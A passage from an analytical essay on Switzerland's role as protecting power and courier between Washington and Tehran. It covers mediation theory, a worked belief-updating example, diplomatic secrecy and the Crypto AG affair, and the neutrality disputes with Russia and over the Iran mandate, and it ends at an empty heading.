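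They prove that the two countries can reach exactly the same outcomes with such a mediator as they could by talking directly. Suppose the mediator listens to both sides and then recommends what each should do, sometimes partly at random. The proof replaces her with direct talks in which each country announces its position and a random number. The countries add the two numbers and use the digits after the decimal point to pick a recommendation, with the same odds she would have used. Neither side can rig this draw, because the other's number is random. If one side does not follow the recommendation, the other refuses the deal and they fight. Neither gains from lying to the other if it would not have gained from lying to the mediator.

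B therefore has a reason to lie to a mediator whose messages A will believe. B can safely tell the truth to a mediator A will not believe, but then it does no good.

Fey and Ramsay's assumptions suit a Swiss ambassador carrying notes between Washington and Tehran better than Kydd's do. But their theorem compares mediation with direct talks, and enemies without embassies may have no direct talks. Fey and Ramsay acknowledge this and give Iran and the United States as an example. For such countries, a courier can be as valuable as a direct line of communication. In 2003, however, the two governments were already talking directly, since Zarif was meeting American diplomats. On this theory, Guldimann could add nothing to those meetings except deniability, which the model leaves out.

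The result also depends on how much the two sides' interests conflict. In games where both sides mainly need to coordinate, a mediator can sometimes achieve what direct talk cannot. Other theorists have found different results when the uncertainty is about who would win a war rather than how much each side minds fighting.

Fey and Ramsay test their claim on 688 crises between 1937 and 1984. Disputes were more likely to end where a third party arbitrated or got negotiations started. Where it acted only as a go-between, they found no significant effect. This supports their claim only weakly, because the estimate is compatible with anything from a 40% cut in the odds of a dispute ending to more than a tripling. In the same data, those odds were nearly three times as high where third parties helped the two sides communicate without taking part, for instance by providing a meeting place. Much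 of Switzerland's work as a host is of this kind.

They also cite a study by Burcu Savun, which estimated a mediator's chance of success at about 1% with no independent information and about 40% with a lot of it. Savun counted diplomatic representation in the countries in dispute as one source of information. By that measure, the Swiss have a source of their own, and are more than couriers, while their embassy in Tehran is open. Closing it in 2025 and 2026 made them more like the mediator in the theorem, who knows only what the two sides choose to tell her.

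### Why a private threat can work

Governments have sent private threats throughout the history of diplomacy, although an older theory holds that leaders should make their threats in public. According to this theory, an opponent takes a president's televised threat seriously because the president will look weak at home if he backs down. A private threat carries no such penalty, so it ought to be easy to ignore.

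Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) explains this by assuming that the receiver of a threat has a domestic audience too. A public threat is more credible than a private one, but it is harder for a leader to obey because giving in publicly is humiliating. In the model, these effects can offset each other, so that a private threat with limited credibility can be as effective as a fully credible public one. Kurizaki's historical example is the Alaska boundary dispute, which the United States and Britain settled in 1903.

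Of the three models, this one best fits a pure courier, which needs no information or influence and only has to deliver the threat and keep it secret. But the receiver must be able to hide what it gives up. Iran could not have complied in secret with the American warning about the Strait of Hormuz in May 2026, because others could see the ships go through. The receiver can also end the secrecy itself, as Iran did in January 2020 when an admiral described the American note on television.

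Newer archival work supports private messages for a different reason. Katagiri and Min (2019), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used machine learning to analyse more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63. They argue that officials in a crisis are overloaded with information, and that a private message is more precise and easier to notice than a speech. Private Soviet statements influenced the White House's assessments, though Katagiri and Min conclude that material actions were the main signals. Washington and Moscow had embassies in each other's capitals, so the study is better evidence about private messages in general than about those carried by a third party. It still suggests that, even if a courier cannot make a message more honest, he can help by making sure the right official notices it.

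### A worked example

Suppose a government receives a note in which its enemy claims to want restraint. Before the note arrived, the government thought there was a 40% chance that this was true. If it is false, the enemy is lying and plans to attack. How much should the note change the government's estimate?

We can imagine 100 such situations, 40 with an enemy that wants restraint and 60 with a deceiver. An enemy that wants restraint always sends the note. If every deceiver sends it too, the government gets 100 notes and learns nothing from them, so its belief that the enemy wants restraint stays at 40%. If deceivers send the note only half the time, perhaps because they fear for their reputation, the government gets 40 honest notes and 30 deceptive ones, and its belief rises to 40 out of 70, or 57%.

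The result changes if there is also a 30% chance that someone else, such as an eager ambassador, wrote the note and would have sent it whatever the enemy wanted. In 18 of the 60 situations with a deceiver, the note comes from this other author. In the remaining 42, the deceiver sends it half the time, which adds 21 notes. The government now receives 40 notes when the enemy wants restraint and 39 when it does not, so its belief that the enemy wants restraint rises only to 51%.

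| How often a deceiver would send the note | Belief if the note is certainly the enemy's | Belief with a 30% chance of another author |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 40% | 40% |
| Half the time | 57% | 51% |
| One time in ten | 87% | 64% |
| Never | 100% | 69% |

A courier who can prove that a note is authorised moves the government from the right-hand column to the middle one. That proof makes no difference in the top row but matters a great deal lower down. The officials who argued about Guldimann's fax disagreed partly about which row applied. Bolton thought Iran would always be happy to send such a paper to gain time. If so, it hardly mattered who had written it. Nasr thought the Iranians who sent it were taking a serious risk. If he was right, it was well worth asking Zarif whether the paper was real.

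## What keeps the messages secret

A government can obey a private threat more easily than a public one, so the United States and Iran need their courier to be discreet as well as accurate. Diplomatic law, the equipment and the diplomats themselves all help protect messages on the Swiss channel. Each of these protections has failed somewhere, but there is no public evidence that an outsider has ever read an American or Iranian message on the Swiss network.

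### Diplomatic law

Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires a host state to "permit and protect free communication" by an embassy for official purposes. The embassy may use couriers and codes, and its official correspondence is inviolable. The host may not open or hold up the diplomatic bag, the sealed container in which a government sends papers to and from its missions. Under Article 22, the host's agents may not enter the embassy without the permission of the head of mission. Article 24 protects the embassy's archives and documents wherever they are, including an American note in the Swiss ambassador's briefcase.

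Governments mostly keep these rules. Eileen Denza, a professor of international law, mentions the "high degree of observance" in her introductory note for the United Nations. An important reason is that every host state has its own embassies abroad that it wants left alone.

An embassy can detect a break-in or an opened diplomatic bag much more easily than a tapped telephone line, because the host can copy an encrypted signal without leaving physical evidence. Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations also requires an embassy to get the host's consent before installing a radio transmitter, so an embassy without that consent may have to send its messages over lines the host controls. If Switzerland caught Iran listening, it could protest or expel Iranian diplomats. It could also break off relations, but that would close the channel it was trying to protect.

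Some violations of diplomatic secrecy are open. The students who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 pieced together its shredded documents and published them. The International Court of Justice ruled in May 1980 that Iran had broken the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, but the ruling did not free the hostages.

### The sealed room and the machine

A sealed room and key cards protect the encrypted fax in Tehran from burglars and other staff. Once a message leaves the building, its secrecy depends on the encryption, and therefore on whoever designed the machine.

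No public source names the maker of the device that encrypts the faxes. Electrospaces lists three likely Swiss products: the Omnisec 525, which was on sale in 2007, and two models by Crypto AG, the later of which was still on sale in 2011. Such a device sits between an ordinary fax machine and the telephone line and scrambles the signal before it enters the public network, so someone with access to the line can record the signal but should not be able to read it. Journalists have since reported that both manufacturers had ties to American intelligence.

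### Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish owner of a cipher-machine business, established Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952. According to *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020), he had a "handshake deal" with the American cryptologist William Friedman that let the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, decide which countries got machines it could break. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company for $5.75 million.

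The fullest account is Miller's (2020) *The intelligence coup of the century*, a Washington Post investigation based on a leaked 96-page CIA history and a German oral history. The CIA and the NSA had a say in whom Crypto AG hired, weakened its algorithms and chose where it sold. Liechtenstein law hid the owners' names. The machines still turned messages into gibberish, so customers could not easily tell that the NSA could decrypt them.

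More than 120 countries bought machines from Crypto AG, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never bought any. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the diplomatic cables and other foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto AG machines.

The Americans read several customers' messages during negotiations or wars. In 1978 they read Egypt's messages about its strategy at Camp David, while President Carter was mediating between Egypt and Israel. They read Iranian messages during the hostage crisis, and in 1982 they passed Argentine messages to Britain. Switzerland was representing Britain in Buenos Aires at the time, so Swiss diplomats were delivering British notes to the Argentine government while Britain was receiving Argentine messages encrypted on a Swiss company's machines. The diplomats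 very probably didn't know this, but they would have had trouble convincing the Argentines.

Iran came close to exposing the operation. In 1992 it arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months on accusations of spying. Bühler did not know he was selling rigged machines. The company dismissed him soon after his return, and the press took up his story. The BND, worried about exposure, sold its share to the CIA in 1993. The CIA continued the operation until 2018, when it sold off the company's assets. Journalists revealed the agencies' ownership in February 2020, about five weeks after the Swiss had carried the messages about Soleimani.

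### What Swiss officials knew

The Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services (GPDel) questioned 32 current and former officials. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that American and German intelligence owned Crypto AG. The service did not try to stop the operation, and it collected technical details of the company's weak machines so that it could break their encryption too.

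In 1994 the Swiss federal police investigated who owned Crypto AG. They questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company, and traced the ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with German capital. The Swiss intelligence service knew the answer but told the police it had no indication that foreign intelligence agencies were behind the firm. The police gave up in 1995. The committee concluded that the service had put its own intelligence gathering and its good relations with the Americans above the law, which it had no authority to do.

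After 2001 the service got its information about the machines with American consent. The committee therefore considered this cooperation between the two countries' intelligence services, and held the Swiss authorities jointly responsible for what Crypto AG did. It also found that Swiss law allowed such cooperation and that the intercepted messages had been useful to Switzerland.

Almost nobody in Bern knew the secret. The head of the service shared it with one or two colleagues at a time, and no defence minister heard of it until August 2019. In 2017 staff told the service's director, Markus Seiler, about it, but he refused a written note. Seiler then became secretary-general of the foreign ministry, which runs the channel between Washington and Tehran. The committee reported no sign that anyone else in the ministry knew.

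According to the CIA history, however, a member of parliament on the company's board told Kaspar Villiger, then defence minister, who the owners were. The board member denied having known, and Villiger did not remember being told. The committee could not settle the question. It found that the CIA history was often careless about Swiss details, but also that Swiss intelligence had destroyed some of its correspondence with foreign services between 2011 and 2014. The committee's conclusion that ministers did not know therefore rests on incomplete files and the memories of people with reputations to protect.

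### Did the Swiss government have secure machines?

Defenders of the Swiss channel can reply, with good evidence, that Crypto AG sold weak machines to foreigners and secure ones to the Swiss government. According to the GPDel, every check confirmed that Crypto AG had never supplied Swiss authorities with a weak device. The Swiss could inspect the equipment they bought and even influence its design, because the company developed and built it in Switzerland.

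The committee also found that another Swiss company had sold insecure devices to the federal administration, including the intelligence services, and to two large firms. It did not name the company. Swissinfo's *Second Swiss firm allegedly sold encrypted spying devices* reports that Swiss public television, SRF, identified it in November 2020 as Omnisec, one of Crypto AG's main competitors. The bank UBS was also a customer. Ueli Maurer, a cryptologist who advised Omnisec, told SRF that the NSA had contacted the company through him in 1989. The weak devices belonged to the OC-500 series, and Swiss authorities noticed the problem only in the mid-2000s.

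The defence ministry then fixed the weaknesses, according to the committee. It is not publicly known whether the foreign ministry had bought any of these devices or used one in Tehran. The Omnisec 525, one of the fax encryptors that Electrospaces lists, appears from its number to belong to the same series. The claim that the Swiss had secure versions is therefore convincing for Crypto AG's machines but not for Swiss equipment in general. Inspecting a machine helps only if the inspectors find the weakness, which took them years in this case.

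Switzerland has few encryption suppliers to choose from. The Federal Council (Bundesrat) wrote in *Fall Crypto AG* (2021), its reply to the committee, that foreign companies supplied all the encryption it used for documents classified "internal" and "confidential", the lower levels of secrecy. It thought it could largely rely on Swiss suppliers for a few critical systems, such as the foreign ministry's network abroad, but only one Swiss-controlled supplier was left. That supplier is probably CyOne, which managers of Crypto AG created from part of the company in 2018. Miller reports that CyOne's chief executive had run Crypto AG for almost two decades under CIA ownership. CyOne says it has no ties to any foreign intelligence service.

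### What the affair does to trust in a Swiss courier

If the Americans could read everything on the Swiss network, they would learn little from the messages between Washington and Tehran, since they write or receive all of them. They might see an Iranian reply slightly early, as they did with Japan's cables in 1945. The Swiss ambassador's reports to Bern would reveal far more, because he might describe how nervous a minister looked or mention something Iran had asked him not to pass on. If a third country such as Israel could read the network, Iran and the United States would both have much more to lose.

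Iran's own cipher machines were probably a greater threat to its secrecy than the Swiss ones. If its foreign ministry used rigged equipment to discuss a reply with its embassies, the Americans could follow the discussion before the Swiss received the final text, and even an honest courier could not have prevented it.

The worst part of the affair for Switzerland's reputation is how few people knew. A Swiss foreign minister could have sincerely promised Iran complete discretion while Swiss intelligence was working with the CIA. Iran cannot know whether Swiss ministers are better informed today. They are certainly more alert to the problem, and the Federal Council has agreed to define which intelligence activities it must be told about.

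The Federal Council maintained that the affair had not harmed Switzerland's credibility, since hardly any foreign government reacted. This is weak evidence because, as Swissinfo pointed out, a government that complained would have had to admit its own negligence. Iran's behaviour is better evidence. Iran suspected Crypto AG enough to jail a salesman in 1992, and was still sending messages through the Swiss in 2024, four years after the revelations. But it may have kept using the channel because it had few others, or because it assumes that every channel leaks.

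Choosing another neutral state would not have avoided the problem. Sweden, which represents the United States in North Korea, belonged to the Maximator alliance, but Switzerland did not. The alliance's codebreakers, from five European countries, had worked together since 1976. Its members shared the algorithms of Crypto AG's weakened machines, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020).

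### Spying on the diplomats

Encryption can't protect a message if a spy can get it from the person who carries it. In July 2025 Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service named Iran, Russia, China and North Korea as the four states that had stepped up their spying on the country. According to The Jerusalem Post, the service wrote that representing the United States in Tehran "increases the visibility of Swiss personnel to hostile services". It warned of "direct pressure" on Swiss staff abroad and called for tighter security at the embassy.

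The evening before, the Swiss broadcasters SRF and RTS had shown an investigation into several unexplained deaths of Swiss citizens in Iran. One of the dead was the embassy's first secretary, who fell from a high-rise in Tehran in May 2021. Iranian authorities ruled her death a suicide. A man who said he was a former officer of the Revolutionary Guards told the broadcasters that someone had pushed her from her 17th-floor balcony after a surveillance operation went wrong.

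This very serious accusation rests largely on one man's word. Iran has refused to give Switzerland the full files, so nobody outside Iran can properly test his account or the official one. The refusal looks bad, but governments that distrust foreigners withhold files for many reasons. There is a much stronger case that the embassy was under routine surveillance. Former Swiss intelligence officials told SRF that the American mandate made Swiss diplomats prime targets, and Iran would have obvious reasons to watch people who carry American messages and visit American prisoners.

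Secrets can also leak in Bern. Swissinfo's *The Russia affair in the Swiss secret service* reports that Swiss intelligence staff allegedly passed highly sensitive data to Russian services through contacts at the software company Kaspersky. According to a second Swissinfo report, the leak lasted around five years. The Swiss service acted only after friendly services threatened to stop working with it. Neither report suggests that the data included messages between the United States and Iran.

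### Can a courier also be one side's source?

On visits to Washington, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran briefs American defence and intelligence officials, whom Hinshaw and colleagues describe as "eager to tap his knowledge" of Iranian politics.

Article 3 of the Vienna Convention lists reporting on the host country among an embassy's functions, provided that diplomats use lawful means and report to their own government. Briefing another government's intelligence officers goes further, even for a protecting power whose mandate gives it a reason to do so. Pakistan could offer Iran the same service in Washington, though American politics are much easier to follow from newspapers than Iranian politics are.

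A courier can probably report on the host country's politics without betraying anyone, as long as he keeps quiet about what he learns in confidence while handling messages. Iran has known about the briefings since at least January 2020, when the Wall Street Journal described them. It could have declared the ambassador unwelcome at any time, but it has not done so publicly.

An ambassador can find it hard to separate general political analysis from what he learned in confidence. An American official may ask him whether the Iranian foreign minister was bluffing when he handed over a note. If the ambassador gives his opinion, he is using a confidential meeting to help one side. If he declines to answer only that question, the official may infer something from the refusal. In wartime, even answering general questions can be dangerous. A description of who really makes decisions in Tehran is ordinary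 political analysis in peacetime, but during a war it could help an air force choose targets.

The briefings may also put the embassy's staff at greater risk. An Iranian security officer who knows about them could reasonably see the embassy as an American listening post and have its diplomats followed. Switzerland could reduce the risk by having someone from Bern who never handles messages give the briefings, but then the Americans would not hear from the person they most want to hear from.

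### What a leak would cost the courier

A courier's simplest reason to keep quiet is that it could lose the role if it leaked. Switzerland gains a lot from the role, including access to officials in Washington. Hinshaw and colleagues write that Swiss businesses also had a head start on their rivals when the United States lifted its sanctions on Iran. A former ambassador told them, "It is also good for our interests."

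Suppose that the role is worth V a year to the courier, and that the courier cares somewhat less about each year than about the one before it. The weight it gives to next year, compared with this year, is δ, a number between 0 and 1. All its future years in the role are then worth δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δV/(1−δ). If leaking a message would bring a one-off gain of G but end the role for good, the courier does better to keep silent as long as

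G ≤ δV/(1−δ).

With V = 1 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The protecting power would be tempted to leak only if the leak were worth more than nine times the value of one year in the role.

The limit falls sharply if the role may end anyway. If there is a 30% chance each year that it ends, the weight on next year drops to 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the limit drops to 0.63/0.37, or about 1.7 years of the role. A leak worth two years of the role would then tempt the courier. The two governments should therefore worry more about a courier they are about to replace than about one they expect to need for decades.

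The formula assumes that the betrayed government always finds out who leaked the message. Often it will not, because several people in three capitals have seen the message and any of them could have leaked it. If the chance of tracing the leak to the courier is only one in five, the expected loss and the limit are both a fifth as large.

| | Every leak traced | One leak in five traced |
|---|---|---|
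| Role secure | 9 | 1.8 |
| 30% yearly chance that the role ends | 1.7 | 0.34 |

In the bottom right-hand corner, a leak is enough to tempt the courier if it is worth about as much as four months in the role. Unbreakable encryption would make the courier more reliable here, because there would be fewer other suspects if a message leaked.

Some omissions make the reasons for secrecy look weaker than they are. Switzerland could lose its other mandates too if it leaked a message, which would make its loss larger than V. Many diplomats would also keep a secret because they had promised to, or because Swiss law punishes officials who reveal one.

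A more serious problem is that the formula treats the courier as a single person. An underpaid employee might sell a message for a tiny fraction of its value to Switzerland, because he gets all the money and bears little of the loss. The same can be true of a whole department. Swiss intelligence gained from its knowledge of Crypto AG's machines, while the foreign ministry would have had to face any angry customers.

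The formula also applies only to leaks by the courier. Nearly everything the public knows about the contents of the January 2020 messages came from American and Iranian officials, who had their own reasons to talk and no role as courier to lose.

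## How a neutral state gains and loses acceptance

A protecting power needs the consent of two hostile governments. In Swissinfo's *‘Good officer’ looks back on Tehran role*, Philippe Welti, the Swiss ambassador to Iran from 2004 to 2008, says that the American request for a mandate expressed "a very high degree of trust", and that Iran had to show the same trust by agreeing to it. "Trust" may be too warm a word for Iran's attitude in 1980, but both governments had to believe that the Swiss would do them no harm, and they had several reasons to.

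Switzerland had no troops in the Gulf and no territory to gain there, so it could deliver a message without a stake in how the quarrel ended. Welti's rule was that "nothing of me should be in the message". Washington once had to hold a Swiss ambassador in Havana to the same rule, according to the historian Sacha Zala, who directs Dodis. Zala told the Basler Zeitung (2025) that the ambassador was trying to interest Fidel Castro in a rapprochement, and the Americans told him clearly that they wanted no mediation.

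Switzerland also had experience as a protecting power, though partly by luck. Zala says it got its wartime mandates without having tried. It used the work to turn a very modest diplomatic service into a professional one, largely at other countries' expense. Governments then kept asking the Swiss because of this experience.

The third reason was that the Swiss already had an embassy in Tehran, which opened in 1936 and stayed open through the revolution. Welti says a channel has to work around the clock. He had an 11-person section for American interests, and the mandate took up about a third of his own time. A state without an embassy would have to set all this up during a crisis.

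Finally, the Swiss have their own interest in keeping the role. Welti admits this and traces it to the Second World War. The victors tended to assume that a country outside their coalition must have been useful to the other side, and carrying messages let Switzerland show that it was useful to everyone. Today the reward is mostly goodwill in Washington. In June 2025 Christopher Landau, the American deputy secretary of state, thanked the Swiss for their work in Tehran, and Zala did not rule out that the mandate might help them in their tariff dispute with the United States. Washington still imposed tariffs on Swiss goods that year.

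### The Russian refusal of 2022

A neutral state can quickly acquire a stake in a quarrel. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Switzerland did only enough to stop people from using it to get around European Union sanctions. Livia Leu, the foreign ministry's state secretary, was still defending this caution shortly before the invasion of Ukraine. She warned that Switzerland could not fulfil its mandate between Russia and Georgia if it moved too close to one party's position (Ammann 2022, *Die Schweiz*).

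Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and four days later the Federal Council adopted the EU's sanctions. It also closed Swiss airspace to Russian flights, except humanitarian, medical and diplomatic ones. Switzerland had never adopted sanctions on this scale. *Die Schweiz übernimmt die EU-Sanktionen gegen Russland* (Ammann 2022) reports that the government insisted it had taken neutrality into account and still wanted to help resolve the conflict through its good offices. In March Russia put Switzerland on its list of "unfriendly" countries.

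At the end of April President Volodymyr Zelensky said he would like Switzerland to represent Ukraine in Russia. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Aussenpolitischer Bericht 2022* (2023), Swiss and Ukrainian officials then negotiated for two months and finished in early July. The Swiss told the Russian foreign ministry about the talks soon after they began, and once they had a draft they sent Moscow the main points and asked for its consent. The terms are secret, but the main purpose was consular help for Ukrainians living in Russia.

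On 10 August the Swiss ministry confirmed a newspaper report that the outline was ready. Ivan Nechayev, a spokesman for the Russian foreign ministry, responded the next day. He said Switzerland had "unfortunately lost its status of a neutral state" by joining "illegal Western sanctions" and could be neither an intermediary nor a representative, according to Swissinfo's *Russia rejects protecting power mandate agreed by Switzerland and Ukraine*. DW's *Moscow* (2022) also quotes him as saying he found it "completely incomprehensible" that a country could behave like this and still offer its services.

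Nechayev also said that the Swiss had offered to represent Russia in Ukraine. The Federal Council's account mentions only Ukraine's interests in Russia. If Nechayev was right, Moscow turned down an arrangement in which Switzerland would have represented each country in the other, like the one that later made it easier for Mexico and Ecuador to agree.

The Swiss government never accepted that Switzerland had stopped being neutral. Its report for 2022 said only that Russia had not consented by the end of the year. FDFA's *Faktenblatt* (2026) argues that the law of neutrality neither requires nor forbids sanctions. The law applies only to goods that affect a country's ability to fight, which a neutral state must restrict for both sides or for neither. During the Kosovo conflict of 1998–99, for example, Switzerland stayed out of the EU's oil embargo on Yugoslavia, which had no oil of its own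 and depended on imports to keep fighting.

The Swiss applied the same principle to the war in Ukraine. They refused to export arms to either side and could only partly satisfy Western governments that wanted to pass Swiss-made weapons on to Kyiv. As a result, some of those governments began to doubt whether Switzerland was a reliable supplier.

The legal argument is sound, but it did not address Moscow's objection. According to the FDFA's *Questions and answers on Switzerland's neutrality*, the Federal Council had also concluded that the sanctions would not compromise Switzerland's credibility as a neutral. But Bern could not decide this, because it depended on how Russia and Ukraine saw Switzerland. A host state may refuse a protecting power for any reason, and Russia had just refused Switzerland. Ukraine had asked for Swiss representation two months after Switzerland adopted the sanctions,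 so the sanctions probably did not hurt Switzerland's standing in Kyiv.

Moscow may not have been judging intermediaries by their neutrality either. In July 2022, three weeks before Nechayev spoke, Russia signed an agreement in Istanbul to let Ukrainian grain leave through the Black Sea. Turkey, which helped broker it, is a NATO member but had not joined the sanctions. Russia may also have been unwilling to let any country's consular officials look into how it was treating Ukrainians.

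Russia's position has hardly changed since. Sergey Garmonin, its ambassador in Bern, later said that Swiss mediation was "out of the question" (Swissinfo's *Ambassador*). In December 2025 he credited the Swiss with avoiding the "openly Russophobic rhetoric" of Berlin, Paris and London, but still considered their policy unfriendly, according to TASS's *Swiss authorities do not resort to blatantly Russophobic rhetoric* (2025).

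### Why Russia kept the Georgian mandates

Russia has meanwhile kept Switzerland as its own protecting power in Georgia. When the two governments agreed on that mandate in 2008, the Swiss foreign minister, Micheline Calmy-Rey, called it "proof of the trust the Russian government has placed in Switzerland" (Swissinfo's *Bern to represent Russia in Georgia*). Officially, Russia no longer trusts Switzerland, but FDFA's *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Russia* (2026) confirms that Switzerland still represents Russia in Tbilisi and Georgia in Moscow.

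Mikhail Galuzin, a Russian deputy foreign minister, gives reasons for moving talks out of Switzerland that would also disqualify the Swiss from looking after Russia's office in Tbilisi. He wants the international talks on Georgia's breakaway regions to leave Geneva because of "Switzerland's final loss of neutrality". In Sakartvelos Ambebi's *Lavrov's Deputy Calls for Venue Change in Geneva Negotiations*, he asks for a host that has experience with such talks and would avoid any step that might harm a participant's interests. Yet he has discussed Switzerland's mandates to represent Russia and Georgia with the Swiss ambassador as ordinary business, according to InterPressNews' *Mikhail Galuzin discusses issues related to representation of Russian and Georgian interests*.

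Moscow has not publicly explained the difference. The most likely explanation is that the Georgian mandates are useful to Russia and the Ukrainian one would not have been. Russian diplomats run the section in Tbilisi, and the Swiss provide little more than the flag and legal protection. To replace the Swiss, Russia would have to find another state that Georgia would accept, and it might lose its office in the meantime.

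So Leu's warning was wrong about the mandate she had in mind, which survived, but right about the next one. A host has to act to end an existing mandate, and may lose something by doing so, but it can stop a new one by withholding consent.

Switzerland could also still host talks. The United States and Ukraine chose Geneva for a round of negotiations on ending the war, and the Swiss foreign ministry gave neutrality as one of the reasons (FDFA's *Switzerland is committed to peace in Ukraine*). But neither government had objected to Swiss sanctions on Russia.

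### What acceptance costs in Iran

Switzerland has remained accepted in Iran for more than four decades, but critics at home think it has given up too much to do so. The argument resumed in March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to Swissinfo, Iran's government had killed as many as tens of thousands of its own citizens that year.

Gerhard Pfister, a member of parliament for the Centre Party, said the good offices were "very bad services to the Iranian people" and that the war had made the mandate superfluous. Franziska Roth, a Social Democratic senator, wanted the government to give up the mandate. In Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran*, she called it the main reason for Switzerland's "soft-pedalling" towards Tehran and argued that it kept Bern from adopting certain EU sanctions.

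The record supports part of Roth's case. Switzerland adopted the United Nations sanctions on Iran in 2010 and imposed further ones in 2011, in line with the EU and the United States. It tightened them again in 2012 but did not ban trading in crude oil. Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* reports that Switzerland consistently refrained from sanctioning representatives of the regime to avoid spoiling relations. It is harder to show that the mandate was the main reason in every case, because Switzerland is a centre of the world's oil trade and would have had a commercial motive for not banning the crude trade even without an American interests section to protect.

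A few days into the war, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Ali Bahreini, said that Switzerland still played a "constructive role", whereas other European countries had lost theirs, in particular by allowing the UN's sanctions to return (Swissinfo's *Switzerland still plays ‘constructive role’, says Iran’s ambassador*). A defender of the mandate can take this as proof that restraint works, but Roth must have seen it as evidence that Switzerland had traded its restraint for Iran's approval.

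Sanctions against one country can also worry another. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told Swissinfo that Switzerland's sanctions against Russia may have alarmed Iran's government by adding to fears that Iranian money in Switzerland could be frozen again. If he is right, the sanctions reduced Iran's confidence in Switzerland.

Elisabeth Schneider-Schneiter, from Pfister's party, defended the mandate, saying that Switzerland should use its special role to calm the conflict and offer Geneva for negotiations. Mavris reports that successive governments have argued that the mandate earns international goodwill. Monika Schmutz Kirgöz, who heads the foreign ministry's Middle East division, said the crucial point was that the channel "must remain open".

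Others think both camps exaggerate. Roland Büchel of the Swiss People's Party said the work was mostly consular and had not been "a major diplomatic role" for decades, though he thought closing the channel would be "bad and pointless". Laurent Goetschel, who calls Switzerland a postman, also warned against overstating the mandate's importance. Zala dislikes that comparison because the ambassador, unlike a postman, knows what the messages contain.

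Büchel and Roth could both be right, which would be the worst outcome for Bern. The service might have modest value and still have shaped Swiss policy on Iran for years because nobody wanted to be responsible for losing it. But if Switzerland gave it up, the United States would need another protecting power that Iran accepted, and until it found one, Americans in Iranian prisons would have nobody to visit them.

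Calmy-Rey made almost the opposite complaint to Roth's. In April 2026, as Pakistan prepared to host the talks between Washington and Tehran, she said that the Swiss had closed their embassy and brought the ambassador home too early. She called it the "one embassy that had to remain open". She has a point about reliability, since a government is most likely to need a protecting power in wartime. But the Swiss left during heavy bombing, and staying would probably not have won them the talks, because Oman had already been mediating while the embassy was open. The ambassador had also repeatedly offered Switzerland's good offices before he left, and neither side accepted.

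Staying acceptable as a neutral can also strain relations with Washington. Switzerland closed its airspace to American military flights during the Kosovo war of 1999 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Doing so again in 2026 would probably have angered President Trump. Arms exports were an even more awkward issue. The United States is the second-largest buyer of Swiss arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Switzerland does not export arms to Iran, so treating both sides equally could have meant stopping sales to the Americans, from whom it was buying F-35 fighter jets. Swissinfo's *Where Switzerland stands on the Iran war* reports that officials said they were already being cautious about granting export licences, but that Foreign Minister Ignazio Cassis said the threshold for applying neutrality law had not yet been reached, without specifying what that threshold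 was.

### Neutrality or influence?

The states that led the mediation between the United States and Iran in 2026 had influence and close ties in the region, but were not neutral in the Swiss sense. Three years earlier, after China brokered the agreement between Iran and Saudi Arabia that ended two Swiss mandates, Zala said in bz Basel's *Neutralität* (2023) that Swiss politicians vastly overrate good offices. He said Switzerland often lacked the power to mediate, while great powers could enforce the settlements they proposed. Many countries now compete to offer good offices, partly for their image.

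Welti disagrees, at least about Pakistan. He argues that neither side can fully trust a country that bombed Iranian territory in January 2024, killing at least nine people, and that helped the Afghan Taliban against American troops. He contrasts this with Switzerland, which is not known for bombing other countries. Welti runs a consultancy that markets his experience as an ambassador. Events have weakened his argument, as Iran and the United States were still exchanging proposals through Pakistan and Qatar in late November 2026.

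The cases fit only half of a common explanation that reconciles the two views: a courier needs neutrality, and a mediator needs influence. Theory offers some support for this explanation, since in Kydd's model bias can make a mediator's warnings more believable, while a courier with no information of its own gains nothing from bias.

| State and task | Reason to doubt its neutrality | What happened |
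|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, to represent Ukraine in Russia | Sanctions on Russia | Russia refused in 2022 |
| Switzerland, representing Georgia in Russia | The same sanctions | Russia kept the mandate |
| Sweden, representing the United States in North Korea | Joined NATO in 2024 | Its diplomats returned to Pyongyang that September |
| Pakistan, representing Iran in Washington and mediating | Bombed Iranian territory in 2024 | Both sides accepted it as mediator in 2026 |
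| Qatar, mediating between the United States and Iran | Hosts a large American base | Both sides used it in 2025 and 2026 |

Sweden's case shows that a courier need not be neutral. Iran's acceptance of Pakistan is harder to explain, because air strikes are a worse offence than sanctions. The difference may be what the third state can offer. Iran wanted a mediator who could get a hearing in Washington and perhaps win concessions there, and it could overlook a lot to get one. A courier brings no concessions, so it has little to offer that would outweigh a grievance. The Georgian mandates also fit this explanation, because the Swiss were giving Russia something it wanted to keep.

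A state that has influence because it is close to a conflict can get dragged into it. Qatar, which unlike Switzerland was within Iran's range, refused to mediate in March 2026 while Iran was attacking it. Daniel Moeckli, who heads the Center for Security Studies in Zurich, told Swissinfo that mediators rarely manage such processes alone any more, and Switzerland has adapted by working with partners, as it did when it hosted Oman-mediated talks in Geneva.

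The division of labour between protecting powers and mediators can also shift, because mediators carry messages too. When Pakistani and Qatari officials are already travelling between Washington and Tehran, the two governments have less reason to call the Swiss. Moeckli thinks the Swiss channel, one of many between the two capitals, "may have lost some of its earlier dynamics".

### The vote of September 2026

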